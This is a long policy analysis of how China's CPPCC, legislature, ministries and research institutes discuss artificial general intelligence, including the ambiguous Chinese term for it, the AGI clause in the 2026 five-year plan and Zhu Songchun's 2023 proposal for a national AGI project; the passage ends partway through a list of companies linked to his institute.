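# How China's Advisory and Policy Bodies Discuss Artificial General Intelligence and Its Governance

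## The bodies that advise and the forms their advice takes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in most of those tasks. Chinese documents usually use the term 通用人工智能 (literally "general AI"), which can mean either AGI or AI with many uses.

Communist Party leaders decide whether the Chinese state pursues AGI and under what rules. They take advice from many sources, including a national political conference, legislators, the scientific academies, state-backed laboratories and university institutes. The largest and most visible of these is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Its National Committee has about 2,100 members and meets in Beijing each March alongside the legislature, and the Chinese press calls the two meetings the "two sessions". The CPPCC can make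 recommendations, but it cannot pass laws, spend public money or give orders to ministries. When a member proposes a national AI programme, the proposal alone does not show whether anyone with power agrees.

### Who decides

The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, has seven members. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, an online guide to the leadership, lists them in rank order: Xi Jinping, the general secretary; Li Qiang, who as premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet; Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature; Wang Huning, who chairs the CPPCC's National Committee; and then Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi. Wang therefore chairs an advisory body and sits on the committee that receives its advice. Through him, CPPCC members have a short route to the top leaders, who in turn have direct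 influence over what the members discuss.

The wider Politburo had 24 members when the Party renewed it in October 2022. Chatham House (2023), the London foreign-affairs institute, counted five prominent scientists among them and took their appointment as a sign that Xi was determined to make China self-reliant in technology.

Major policy starts in the Party and reaches the state afterwards. In 2023 the Party's Central Committee adopted a plan to reorganise Party and state bodies, including the science ministry. On 10 March the NPC approved the part that concerned the State Council (Wenhui Daily, *十四届全国人大一次会议关于国务院机构改革方案的决定*, 2023). The Central Committee likewise adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan before NPC deputies reviewed the draft outline in March 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, described this sequence as the Party's positions becoming the will of the state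 by legal procedure, in a report published beside China Information News' *全国政协十四届四次会议闭幕* (2026). The China Project's *The men and policies determining China's future* calls the CPPCC "toothless" and says the Party makes the real decisions in secretive gatherings and announces them at the two sessions. The March meetings are usually called a "rubber stamp", a label that probably fits the annual vote on plans better than it fits the NPC Standing Committee, which works through draft laws between the sessions.

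Ministries then write the detail. On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, and other departments issued an action plan on international AI cooperation. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, also make AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration has enforcement powers that no advisory body has. According to the technology chapter of Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, in 2021 the regulator investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi over its New York share listing, blocked its app and stopped it from registering new users, and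 DiDi eventually delisted.

### The CPPCC and its members

The CPPCC's first session, in September 1949, exercised the functions of the future legislature and adopted the document that served as a provisional constitution. The CPPCC has been a consultative body since the NPC began work in 1954. The CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024) lists three main functions. "Political consultation" means discussing major policies before the leadership decides on them and while officials carry them out. "Democratic oversight" means commenting on and criticizing how the state applies its laws and policies. The third function, taking part in the deliberation of state affairs, consists of surveys, research reports and recommendations to Party and state organs.

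In his speech on the 75th anniversary of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), *在庆祝中国人民政治协商会议成立 75 周年大会上的讲话* (2024), Xi called it a political organisation led by the Communist Party. The CPPCC National Committee defines "consensus-building" to mean both that other parties and social groups accept the Party's propositions and that the Party takes their suggestions into its policies. A speech on AI at a CPPCC meeting can therefore be advice to the Party or a statement of the Party's own policy line, and it is often hard to tell which from outside. Members must uphold Party leadership as a condition of membership. They can argue about means, money and timing, and they can criticise how a ministry works, but open opposition to a programme that the Central Committee has already adopted would be surprising. The lack of such opposition is therefore weak evidence about what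 members privately think.

Members are chosen without a public vote. According to the CPPCC, candidates emerge from "extensive consultations within their respective circles", and the National Committee's Standing Committee decides whom to admit. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral says the Communist Party chooses them every five years. The two accounts are compatible, since the Party leads the consultations. At least 60 percent of each new committee must come from outside the Party, but the eight smaller parties that hold seats all accept Communist leadership, and none is an opposition party in the usual sense.

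The present National Committee, the fourteenth, began its five-year term in March 2023 with 2,172 members. By the closing meeting in March 2026, the number due to attend had fallen to 2,125, of whom 2,059 came. Members are divided into 34 groups, which the CPPCC calls sectors. *Change reflects desire to adapt quickly and move with the times* (Zhang, 2023) counts ten of these as political (the Communist Party, the eight smaller parties and people of no party). The others represent mass organisations, such as the trade unions, and professions or communities, such as education, economics, religion and Hong Kong. At the start of the term, the science and technology sector had 107 seats and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, had another 43, together about 7 percent of the total. The share of scientists is higher, because other researchers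 hold seats through education, the smaller parties or Hong Kong. Specialists in AI are still a small minority of the committee, which also discusses subjects such as farming, sport and pensions.

Company founders have had a less secure place. The China Project's *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March* (2023) reported that the CPPCC list for the new term, released in January 2023, no longer included Robin Li of the search company Baidu, William Ding of the games company NetEase or Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou. Pony Ma of Tencent left the NPC at the same time. Reuters' *At China political meeting, internet bosses are out, chip execs are in* (2023) found more people from hardware companies in their place. Bloomberg read the change as a sign that officials distrusted private enterprise and wanted to win the technology race with the United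 States. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, kept his CPPCC seat.

Founders who do sit there raise issues that affect their own businesses. According to Communications Today, Li used his time as a member to suggest that China amend its road traffic law so that companies could sell self-driving technology more easily, while Baidu was investing heavily in it. The suggestion may well have been sensible. Bloomberg reports that Beijing later adopted key policies that Li and Ma had championed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did so because they asked.

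### Proposals, meetings, lectures and interviews

The proposal (提案) is the CPPCC's basic written form of advice. A member, a group of members, a party or one of the CPPCC's own special committees writes a recommendation, and the CPPCC sends it to a government body for a reply. People's Daily (2026) reported that the March 2026 session had received 5,865 proposals by 8 p.m. on 5 March, the day after it opened. After review, the CPPCC filed 5,005, merged 451 with others and turned 409 into less formal comments. Economic subjects made up 42 percent of the filed proposals.

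Of the 5,005 proposals in the same count, members submitted 4,502 in their own names, and parties, sectors or committees submitted the other 503 collectively. About nine in ten "CPPCC proposals" therefore represent the views of the member or members who signed them. Filing means that a proposal passed a review under the CPPCC's rules, and does not imply agreement with its content. A reply does not imply agreement either, because almost every filed proposal receives one. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, put the response rate for the previous year's filed proposals at 99.9 percent. Xinhua's *Top political advisor asks CPPCC members to engage in economic consultations* (2025) reports that the CPPCC's leadership approved a revised draft of the rules on proposals in July 2025.

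CPPCC members' requests are often quite local. Those from Chongqing went to the March 2026 session wanting their region, together with neighbouring Chengdu, to become a national centre for applying AI. Bridging News, a Chongqing outlet, reported that they complained of having no national-level AI laboratory or innovation centre while three coastal and northern regions held more than 70 percent of the country's AI resources. They asked for a coordination mechanism under the NDRC, a key laboratory and subsidies for computing. None of these requests concerns AGI, which shows that "AI" in a CPPCC document may refer to data centres and industrial policy.

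In a biweekly consultative meeting, selected members speak on one subject in front of the chairman, and officials from the responsible ministries brief them and respond. This lets members address ministry officials in person, which they cannot do through a written proposal. The meetings are called biweekly but take place a little more than once a month. The session on 31 July 2026, about the national programme to spread AI through the economy and public services (AI Plus), was the 48th since March 2023. Two months earlier, the CPPCC's leadership adopted revised rules for the format, according to Xinhua's *China's national political advisory body holds leadership meeting* (2026).

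A remote consultation, which English-language notices call a "teleseminar", has a similar purpose, but members take part by video link. Wang chaired one on 11 July 2025 about joining culture with science and technology (CPPCC National Committee, 2025). Among smaller formats, CGTN lists two special consultative meetings, 18 expert consultations, 19 meetings on the handling of proposals and four symposiums on the economy for the year before March 2026. In all, the CPPCC held 98 consultative and deliberative events in 2025, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026).

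In lectures, a member with expertise teaches other members and guests instead of asking a ministry to act. On 1 June 2026 Wong Kam-fai, an associate dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a CPPCC member, spoke about AI and the economy to more than 600 people in the CPPCC's auditorium. According to the CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC holds popular science lecture on building new paradigm of intelligent economy* (2026), he covered the history of the field, large models and AI agents, China's advantages in applying AI, and the resulting challenges, and then took questions. Such a lecture probably affects how several hundred politically connected people understand AI, which could matter a good deal when most of them are not technologists.

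Members also speak in public during the March session. Fourteen of them addressed the full meeting on 7 March 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *CPPCC holds 2nd plenary meeting of annual session* (2026), and others took journalists' questions the same afternoon in what the CPPCC calls "passage interviews". Three days earlier, at a group interview before the opening meeting, the physicist Pan Jianwei talked about Chinese advances in quantum technology, as described in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances in Quantum Technology, Sets Global Records with New Innovations* (2026). These appearances are part of the session's official programme, and their tone tends to be positive. Members also talk to newspapers independently, at greater length and more freely.

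The rarest opportunity for members is to speak to Xi in person for a few minutes. He visits selected groups of members during the session. On 6 March 2024 he joined a meeting of those from the science and technology sector, the environment sector and one of the smaller parties, where six members spoke on subjects ranging from cross-strait supply chains to core internet technology (Xinhua, 2024).

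### Other sources of advice

Several bodies outside the CPPCC also work on AI policy. Some have official standing, while others rely mainly on their reputation or on what they can build.

- NPC deputies can send a written suggestion (建议) to a government body, and thirty or more of them together can submit a bill (议案), a formal motion for the legislature.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering can send advisory reports by their academicians to the Party centre and the State Council.
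- State Council counsellors, whom the premier appoints and who mostly come from outside the Communist Party, can write directly to the cabinet's leaders.
- The national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry set up in 2019 with the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan as chair, can publish principles and ethical norms, though these do not have the force of law.
- Research institutes under ministries, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, can draft standards, test products and prepare the studies that officials use when they write policy.
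- State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, can build and test AI systems and advise from that experience.
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance can publish research and hold discussions with foreign scholars and officials.
- Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance can do much the same from Shanghai, with support from national and city authorities.

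NPC deputies have the strongest formal position on this list because they also vote. There were 2,878 of them in March 2026 (China Information News, 2026). One is Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek, who told Hunan Daily (2026) before the session that he hoped the five-year plan would make specific arrangements for applying AI in industry. But deputies do not control what happens to their suggestions. Under the NPC Standing Committee's work plan for deputies, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度代表工作计划* (2026), the committee's Party group and council of chairpersons choose which suggestions receive priority supervision, and they report important matters to the Party centre.

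The Fudan centre, the youngest body here, opened during the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai. Its director is Jin Li, a geneticist and the university's president, and its executive director is Chen Zhimin, a vice-president. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026) shows the kind of work it had produced after a year: an index that rates AI governance in 40 economies, a report on changes in global AI policy since the 2025 conference, a new journal, and an AI system that helps ethics committees review research. An international advisory board first met, in private, on 18 July 2026. Its co-chairs are Zhao Houlin, a former head of the International Telecommunication Union, and Nicholas Dirks of the New York Academy of Sciences. Most of the centre's work concerns ethics, capacity-building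 in developing countries and international rules. Much of it is also aimed at foreign governments and scholars, so it is a better guide to how China presents its position abroad than to the advice the Politburo receives.

These bodies are less separate than they look in the list, because some people hold positions in more than one. Jin Li directs the Fudan centre, is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is also an NPC deputy. Zhu Songchun, founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, sits on the CPPCC. A well-placed scientist can put the same idea into a proposal, an academy report and a newspaper interview within a few months. Three documents that agree may therefore express only one person's opinion. If a ministry later takes up the idea, it is very difficult to tell which of the three an official read.

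### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all that outsiders know about closed CPPCC meetings comes from readouts, the official summaries published afterwards. The CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026), the readout of the July 2026 meeting on AI Plus, is typical in form. It names the six vice-chairpersons who attended but none of the twelve members who spoke. Wang's remarks take up about twice as many words as those of all twelve members combined, and the members' remarks appear only as points on which "they agreed". If someone objected that the programme was moving too fast, or asked about AGI and got an awkward answer from a ministry, the readout does not record it, and the CPPCC publishes no transcript to check it against.

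Readouts that name speakers are only slightly more informative. Xinhua's account of Xi's 2024 meeting covers the six speakers and their subjects in one sentence, followed by Xi's own speech. The summary of Wong's lecture gives his topics but none of his arguments. It does not mention AGI, but a talk on where large models are heading could easily have touched on AGI without the official summary including it. Readouts are therefore decent evidence of what the leadership was willing to endorse publicly on a given day, but poor evidence of how opinion in the room divided. A topic's absence from a readout proves very little about whether it was discussed.

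Proposals and interviews contain details that readouts leave out, but they have their own bias. Members choose which texts to release, and members backed by companies, laboratories or press offices have the most reason to release theirs. The published arguments about AGI therefore probably over-represent people who would gain from more spending on it.

When a CPPCC member tells a newspaper that AGI is ten years away, or that the state should build it, the statement also carries only that member's authority, even if the headline calls the speaker a "national political adviser". The CPPCC's positions as a body are easy to recognise because members vote on them. At the closing meeting in March 2026, they passed a political resolution, resolutions on the Standing Committee's work report and on the handling of past proposals, and a report on the review of new proposals.

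## What Chinese documents mean by "general artificial intelligence"

English translators of the Chinese term 通用人工智能 have to choose between AGI and AI with many uses. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three translations in use: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Someone who reads only the translations cannot tell that all three come from the same Chinese term.

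The general-purpose meaning is common in writing about industry. An article in China Electronics News (2024) described AI as already in a stage of general AI, represented by large models. CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, measured the "general AI industry" by the market for large language models. Neither can have meant AGI, since no company was selling it. The AGI meaning is more common among scientists. *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a brochure from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses the term in this sense for the institute's research and for the national key laboratory it founded with Peking University in 2023.

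The best clue to what a writer means by "general artificial intelligence" is usually what they contrast it with. If they contrast it with specialised models for hospitals or factories, "general" probably means useful for many tasks. If they contrast it with "weak AI" or the large models that companies already sell, they probably mean AGI. The projects a document funds or calls for are another clue. An agency that wants chips and speech recognition within two years is not describing a machine with human-level abilities. The items listed beside the term are a poorer guide, because officials often list ordinary products alongside speculative ones.

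### The 2017 plan and the Politburo statement of 2023

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the direction of Chinese AI policy before today's large language models existed. Heide found that this plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks a reader could safely take Beijing's 2017 use of "general artificial intelligence" to mean general-purpose AI. The plan's wider aims fit that reading, since none of them requires human-level AI. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Gu, Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a consultation draft from Alibaba and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, summarises them as international competition, economic growth and social development. Because the 2017 plan rarely mentions general systems, it is weak evidence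 about AGI either way.

China's top leadership used the term in a Politburo readout in late April 2023. The readout included the words 要重视通用人工智能发展, which Heide translates as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". Short clauses on innovation and preventing risks followed. According to Heide, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own models.

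The readout does not make clear which meaning the Politburo intended, because it does not contrast general AI with anything or list other technologies beside it. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, quoted the statement and defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition sets a higher bar than a description of a chatbot would, but it does not compare AI with people, and the Politburo may have meant something else.

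Officials' later actions are better evidence of what the term meant. Within weeks the Beijing city government issued two documents with general AI in their titles, and most of their measures were about training large models. The city planned to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, draw on more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and start a "data partnership" with nine initial members. Developers of general-purpose products needed all of this. But the city also wanted research on subjects that fit AGI better: reasoning, AI that acts as an agent, alternative ways of building general AI, and "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people intend.

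Heide reads the whole package as a turn towards the technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. That seems fair, and both companies say they aim at AGI, but the Politburo may not have shared that aim. In 2023, a government would have paid for large models whether it wanted AGI or better office software.

### What the industry ministry and Shanghai asked for

On 28 August 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies, universities and research institutes to take on projects in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. Its notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), uses a method called 揭榜挂帅, roughly "take down the notice and take command". The ministry posts a list of tasks with targets, and organisations volunteer for them. It selects up to five organisations for each direction and gives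 them at most two years. An outside body then tests the results, and the ministry names up to three winners. The notice contains no budget, but MIIT asks the provincial departments and state companies that recommend applicants to help with money and other resources.

The 12 tasks in the ministry's annex on general AI are practical, although listing it alongside the metaverse and brain implants makes it look like a distant prospect.

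| Group | Tasks | Examples of targets for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | AI chips, computing clusters, datasets, risk-control software | A cluster that can grow to at least 1,024 AI processors; 10 terabytes of general text |
| Products | Large models for language, speech, vision and several media at once | Strong results on more than 30 language benchmarks; speech in more than 20 languages |
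| Applications | Manufacturing, public services, scientific research, information security | Use in at least 10 manufacturing companies; at least 30 kinds of security task |

Engineers could measure most of these targets, and none requires human-level ability across most tasks. The risk-control software was meant to deal with poisoned training data, flaws in models, and biased or illegal output. General AI here means general-purpose large models and what companies need to build and use them. The ministry also wanted a large model to serve as a humanoid robot's "brain", but it put that task in the annex on robots rather than under general AI.

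Gu and colleagues used the term quite differently a year later. They wrote in their opening paragraph that large language models had made it possible for AI to move from specialised to general, which they called a leap from weak AI to strong AI. They put 通用人工智能 in brackets after "strong AI" as another name for it. Weak AI usually means systems limited to a narrow range of tasks. "Strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the claim that a computer with the right program would have a mind. Gu and colleagues seem to mean broad, human-like ability, and they don't make Searle's claim.

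The contrast with weak AI points to AGI. Yet the draft says the leap has already begun, with products that it describes a few pages later as useful mainly for office work. Writers who define the term this way may not see a firm line between its two meanings. If large models are the first step towards AGI, then a policy for large models is loosely also a policy for AGI. Alibaba sells large models, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as a step towards AGI, and the draft includes a box that praises Alibaba's own models.

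Shanghai stretched the term further in April 2025. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) used the same method as the ministry to invite projects in "new-generation general AI", which it divided into five directions:

- Embodied intelligence covers humanoid robots that work on their own in real settings, along with their hands, joints, batteries and training data.
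- Scientific intelligence covers models for research, with uses such as drug discovery, new materials and forecasts of extreme weather.
- Spatial intelligence covers systems that perceive or generate three-dimensional spaces, for robots and for virtual and augmented reality.
- Swarm intelligence covers large numbers of AI agents or machines that cooperate, such as groups of drones or factory terminals.
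- Brain-like intelligence covers models that imitate neurons, partly to save energy and partly to stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones.

Successful applicants had two years to finish and had to explain the industrial value of their work. The best could receive money from city and district funds. The commission wrote that general AI had entered a new stage, so it evidently thought general AI already existed. Its list has no separate direction for language models, which were central to the ministry's 2023 list, but it includes humanoid robots, which the ministry had kept separate.

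The commission probably used "general AI" as a convenient name for the kinds of advanced AI it wanted local organisations to work on next. Some Chinese scientists regard robots or brain-like models as routes to AGI, and they could have used Shanghai's money to pursue it, but a weather model or a group of drones is not an attempt at AGI in any ordinary sense.

### The AGI sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

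The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and covering the years to 2030, contains the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Qian translates as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The first half of the same sentence encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. In the next sentence, the plan calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop side by side.

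Qian bases her argument on that next sentence. If 通用人工智能 meant only AI with many uses, the drafters would have had little reason to list general-purpose models separately right after it. She concludes that they were treating AGI and general-purpose models as two lines of work, and that it is no longer safe to read the term as "general-purpose AI", as it was for 2017.

This is a good argument, but the separate naming proves less than it seems to. MIIT's 2023 annex also contains both terms. One task under its general AI heading requires general-purpose large models and industry-specific models that work together in public services. In that document, the models are one part of general AI, and the heading does not mean AGI.

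The plan's verbs support Qian's reading better than its nouns do. The plan uses "promote" for general-purpose models, which Chinese companies already sell, and "explore" for ways to reach general AI. Looking for a way to reach something already on the market would be odd, so "general AI" seems more likely to mean AGI, or at least AI well beyond the models of early 2026.

Specialists who commented on the plan that month disagreed about what the term means. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose" AI. She thinks "general" refers to the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in the same collection, took the phrase to mean artificial general intelligence. Costigan also reads "pathways" as the sign of a longer-term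 goal that will take some years, and notes that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. This reading is hard to reconcile with her translation, because officials would not have to wait several years for AI that only had many uses.

Even if the drafters did mean AGI, they committed the government to very little. The clause has twelve Chinese characters. An online forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, said it was less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and suggested that the drafters probably did not understand what they were writing about. Brevity is poor evidence of that, since they might have been just as brief about something they understood well but considered very uncertain. In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions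 of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous five-year plan, but Costigan found nothing in it closer to AGI than this clause.

The clause is also not prominent in the plan, which has 18 parts and 62 chapters. General AI appears in the fourth part, on digital development, in a section about models and algorithms between sections on computing centres and data. It does not appear in the chapter on the plan's main goals, and Qian notes that AGI is also missing from the executive summary.

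General AI is also absent from the plan's list of future industries, which consists of quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. MIIT had included general AI in its own future-industry call less than three years earlier. Perhaps by 2026 large models had become too ordinary to count as a future industry, while AGI was still too far from being a product.

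The word "explore" (探索) is common in the plan and usually introduces things that officials may try without promising to complete them. The plan uses it for spring and autumn school holidays, offshore computing facilities, trial rules in new industries, and deciding who owns AI-generated works. Its language on priorities is much firmer. The plan calls for extraordinary measures and decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. Officials are to carry out the AI Plus programme "comprehensively", and national spending on research and development is to grow by more than 7 percent a year. The AGI clause has no target, deadline, budget or responsible ministry.

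Exploration can still lead to real work. The drafters used the same verb for new ways of organising research at national laboratories and for long-term funding of basic science, and the government could spend a good deal on both. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not made it the centre of its AI policy. She also warns against judging how determined China is to build advanced AI by whether top policy documents mention AGI. Companies can automate programming and research, for instance, without calling the result AGI.

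### Superintelligence

Superintelligence (超级智能) is easier to interpret because the term has no second, everyday meaning. It does not appear in the plan's three chapters on AI and data, the ministry's 12 general AI tasks or Shanghai's call. By 2026 the idea had entered discussion of how people in China might use such policies. Qian describes academics at leading universities and institutes who present AGI as a way to help manufacturing, public data and scientific research, all of which the state already wants to improve. She thinks official language is loose enough to justify work on "general, or even super, intelligence". The phrase is hers, and she does not quote a Chinese policy document that uses the term "superintelligence".

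## The proposal to make AGI a national project

Three years before the five-year plan included exploring ways to reach general AI, CPPCC member Zhu Songchun wanted the state to go much further. Zhu, a computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), proposed that China give AGI the same priority it once gave to "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), the Mao-era programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Many people in China regard the programme as proof that a poor and isolated country could master advanced technology if the state concentrated on it.

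Zhu made the proposal in March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, a roundup in the newsletter ChinaTalk, links it to the opening of the fourteenth CPPCC National Committee on 4 March, and KPMG's *Takeaways of the 2023 Two Sessions* (2023) dates the first sessions of that committee and the new NPC to 4–13 March. Zhu said that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable only half a year before, and that ChatGPT had made it seem close.

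This account relies on ChinaTalk's translation of a Chinese press report, which summarises the proposal and includes a few quotations. Zhu called AGI the strategic high ground of technological competition for the next ten to twenty years and compared its influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He expected it to disrupt industry, military affairs, social governance and "cognitive confrontation" (roughly, the contest over what people believe). He argued that the first country to build a truly general intelligence would hold an "ace in the hole". He therefore wanted the central government to plan groups of research centres, companies and investment funds, all under domestic control and covering every stage from research to products. The press report does not include a budget, a deadline or the ministry that would be in charge, and it does not mention safety.

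Other members at the same session had narrower aims, mostly in response to ChatGPT. Zhou Hongyi of 360 wanted a large technology company to team up with a research institution, as Microsoft had with OpenAI. Kou Gang, a professor and CPPCC member, asked for a national network linking the country's computing centres, with pay-as-you-go access for small companies. Li Tao, founder of the software company Apus, suggested using China's state-led economy to catch up in AI. He thought this could take 10 to 20 years because China had limited access to advanced chips, according to *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (Feng, 2023). Of the proposals that ChinaTalk collected, only Zhu's made AGI itself the national goal.

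### Testing the comparison

Zhu argues that the state should organise a concentrated effort to develop AGI. He believes that AGI will decide which country leads in technology, that China needs its own route to it, and that concentrated state effort has delivered this kind of breakthrough before.

The claim that AGI will be decisive is plausible but hard to check in advance. An essay from Tsinghua University asks whether AI is a strategic technology, meaning one that affects everything, matters greatly and decides who wins. It cites Henry Kissinger's view that only nuclear weapons, cyber technology and AI qualify. But it also compares AI to the steam engine and the generator, which many countries and companies used at once. It says that a great power must stay in the leading group, a lower bar than being first.

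China was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon and the fifth to launch its own satellite, and it still gained a deterrent and a space programme. The older programme therefore doesn't show that a country has to be first either. If AGI is like the bomb, coming second could be enough for China. Zhu's urgency makes more sense if AGI is different, for instance because the first country to have it could use it to extend its lead. The press report does not include an argument for that. Some Chinese scientists reject the race altogether. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority.

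Zhu cited American spending as a reason for China to act. The press report put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at more than $3 billion, with another $10 billion to come, and American investment in university AGI laboratories at more than $2 billion. It attributed the university figure only to "a credible public document". These figures might justify more Chinese spending, but they do not show that China needs a different method.

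Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better reason. Kou said that foreign companies had almost a monopoly on the basic hardware and software for large models, and that many foreign datasets were closed to Chinese users. Zhu's own research aims at an approach that needs less data and fewer chips, which would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers.

In March 2025 the journal *Science* ran a feature on Zhu's work, which BIGAI reprinted as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). The feature presented a new chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, developed for less than $6 million, as good news for Zhu. The chatbot suggested that Chinese developers could manage with less computing power, but it runs on a large language model, and Zhu says in the same feature that today's popular models are not really intelligent. DeepSeek is also a private company, and it did not need a national AGI project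 to build the model.

Like Zhu, Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought the state should concentrate its efforts. In May 2023 he recommended the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) for AI, according to Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023). Under this system, the state pools money, laboratories and companies behind a priority while keeping a market economy. Bai wanted to use it for breakthroughs in core technologies, which is a broader aim than AGI.

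Under Two Bombs, One Satellite, China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its satellite in 1970. The engineers faced extremely hard problems, but they knew what a finished bomb or satellite had to do, and other countries had already built both. An AGI project would lack that advantage, since nobody had built AGI in 2023 and researchers disagreed about how to do it. Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023) reports remarks that Wang Zhigang, then science minister, made on 5 March, the day after the CPPCC session opened. He said that basic research often has unclear paths, uncertain methods and a high failure rate, and that scientists need an environment that tolerates failure. He was talking about basic research in general, but his description fits AGI much better than it fits a satellite launch.

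There is also no agreed criterion for when AGI has been achieved. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out three requirements that Zhu has proposed. A general AI must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself, and act on its own values instead of being driven by data. No finite test could show that a system can handle unlimited tasks.

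BIGAI has nonetheless built a test, the Tong Test, modelled on the standards doctors and psychologists use to assess infant development. It has five levels and scores vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, along with values. The best-known system the institute has tested is one it built itself, a simulated girl called Tongtong, which it presented in 2024 as the world's first general intelligent agent. In March of that year, Zhu said she had the complete neural and value system of a child of three or four. The institute's 2026 brochure puts her intelligence at the level of a child aged five or six.

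By the institute's own description, a Chinese laboratory had built a first general agent within about a year of the proposal, yet nobody acts as if the race is over. Unlike a Chinese nuclear test, which foreign governments could detect with their own instruments, Tongtong's level is measured on a scale that its makers designed. Other Chinese writers doubt that AGI is the right target. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* reviews the rival definitions and tests, and concludes that the main aim should be trustworthy, usable AI with "bounded" intelligence.

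Someone could accept all three premises and still prefer a different policy. In an April 2023 essay on Peking University's mathematics website, Zhang Zhihua (2023) agreed that a country of China's size needs people who actually build general AI models. But he wanted the state to provide a large shared platform of computing power and data, so that talented people outside the big institutions could gain engineering experience. He also thought that doctoral training geared to project targets no longer served innovation well. His plan would cost the state a lot, but officials would not have to choose a route to AGI or a laboratory to lead the work. That seems an advantage when nobody knows which route will succeed.

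### What the institute stood to gain

Zhu worked and studied in the United States for 28 years before returning in September 2020 to found BIGAI. According to the brochure, BIGAI is a non-profit research institution that Beijing's city government guides and supports, with further help from the science and education ministries. The brochure claims originality for BIGAI's philosophy of giving machines a "heart", its technical method, and its organisation, which the brochure calls a "new whole-nation system".

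That organisation divides the work into three layers. University professors and their students explore ideas freely, an institute outside the universities combines the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with leading companies put those systems to use. The brochure gives BIGAI as the example of the middle layer. If Beijing had adopted Zhu's proposal and organised the national project this way, his own institute would have been an obvious candidate to run that layer.

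There is now private money around the institute as well. The brochure advertises a group of companies in robotics, chips and computing, several of which use the institute's name or technology:

- 暗物智能, which sells computing and AI services, has raised more than 1 billion yuan.
- 德塔智能, which is developing "brains" for humanoid robots, has raised more than 100 million yuan at a stated valuation of 1.5 billion.
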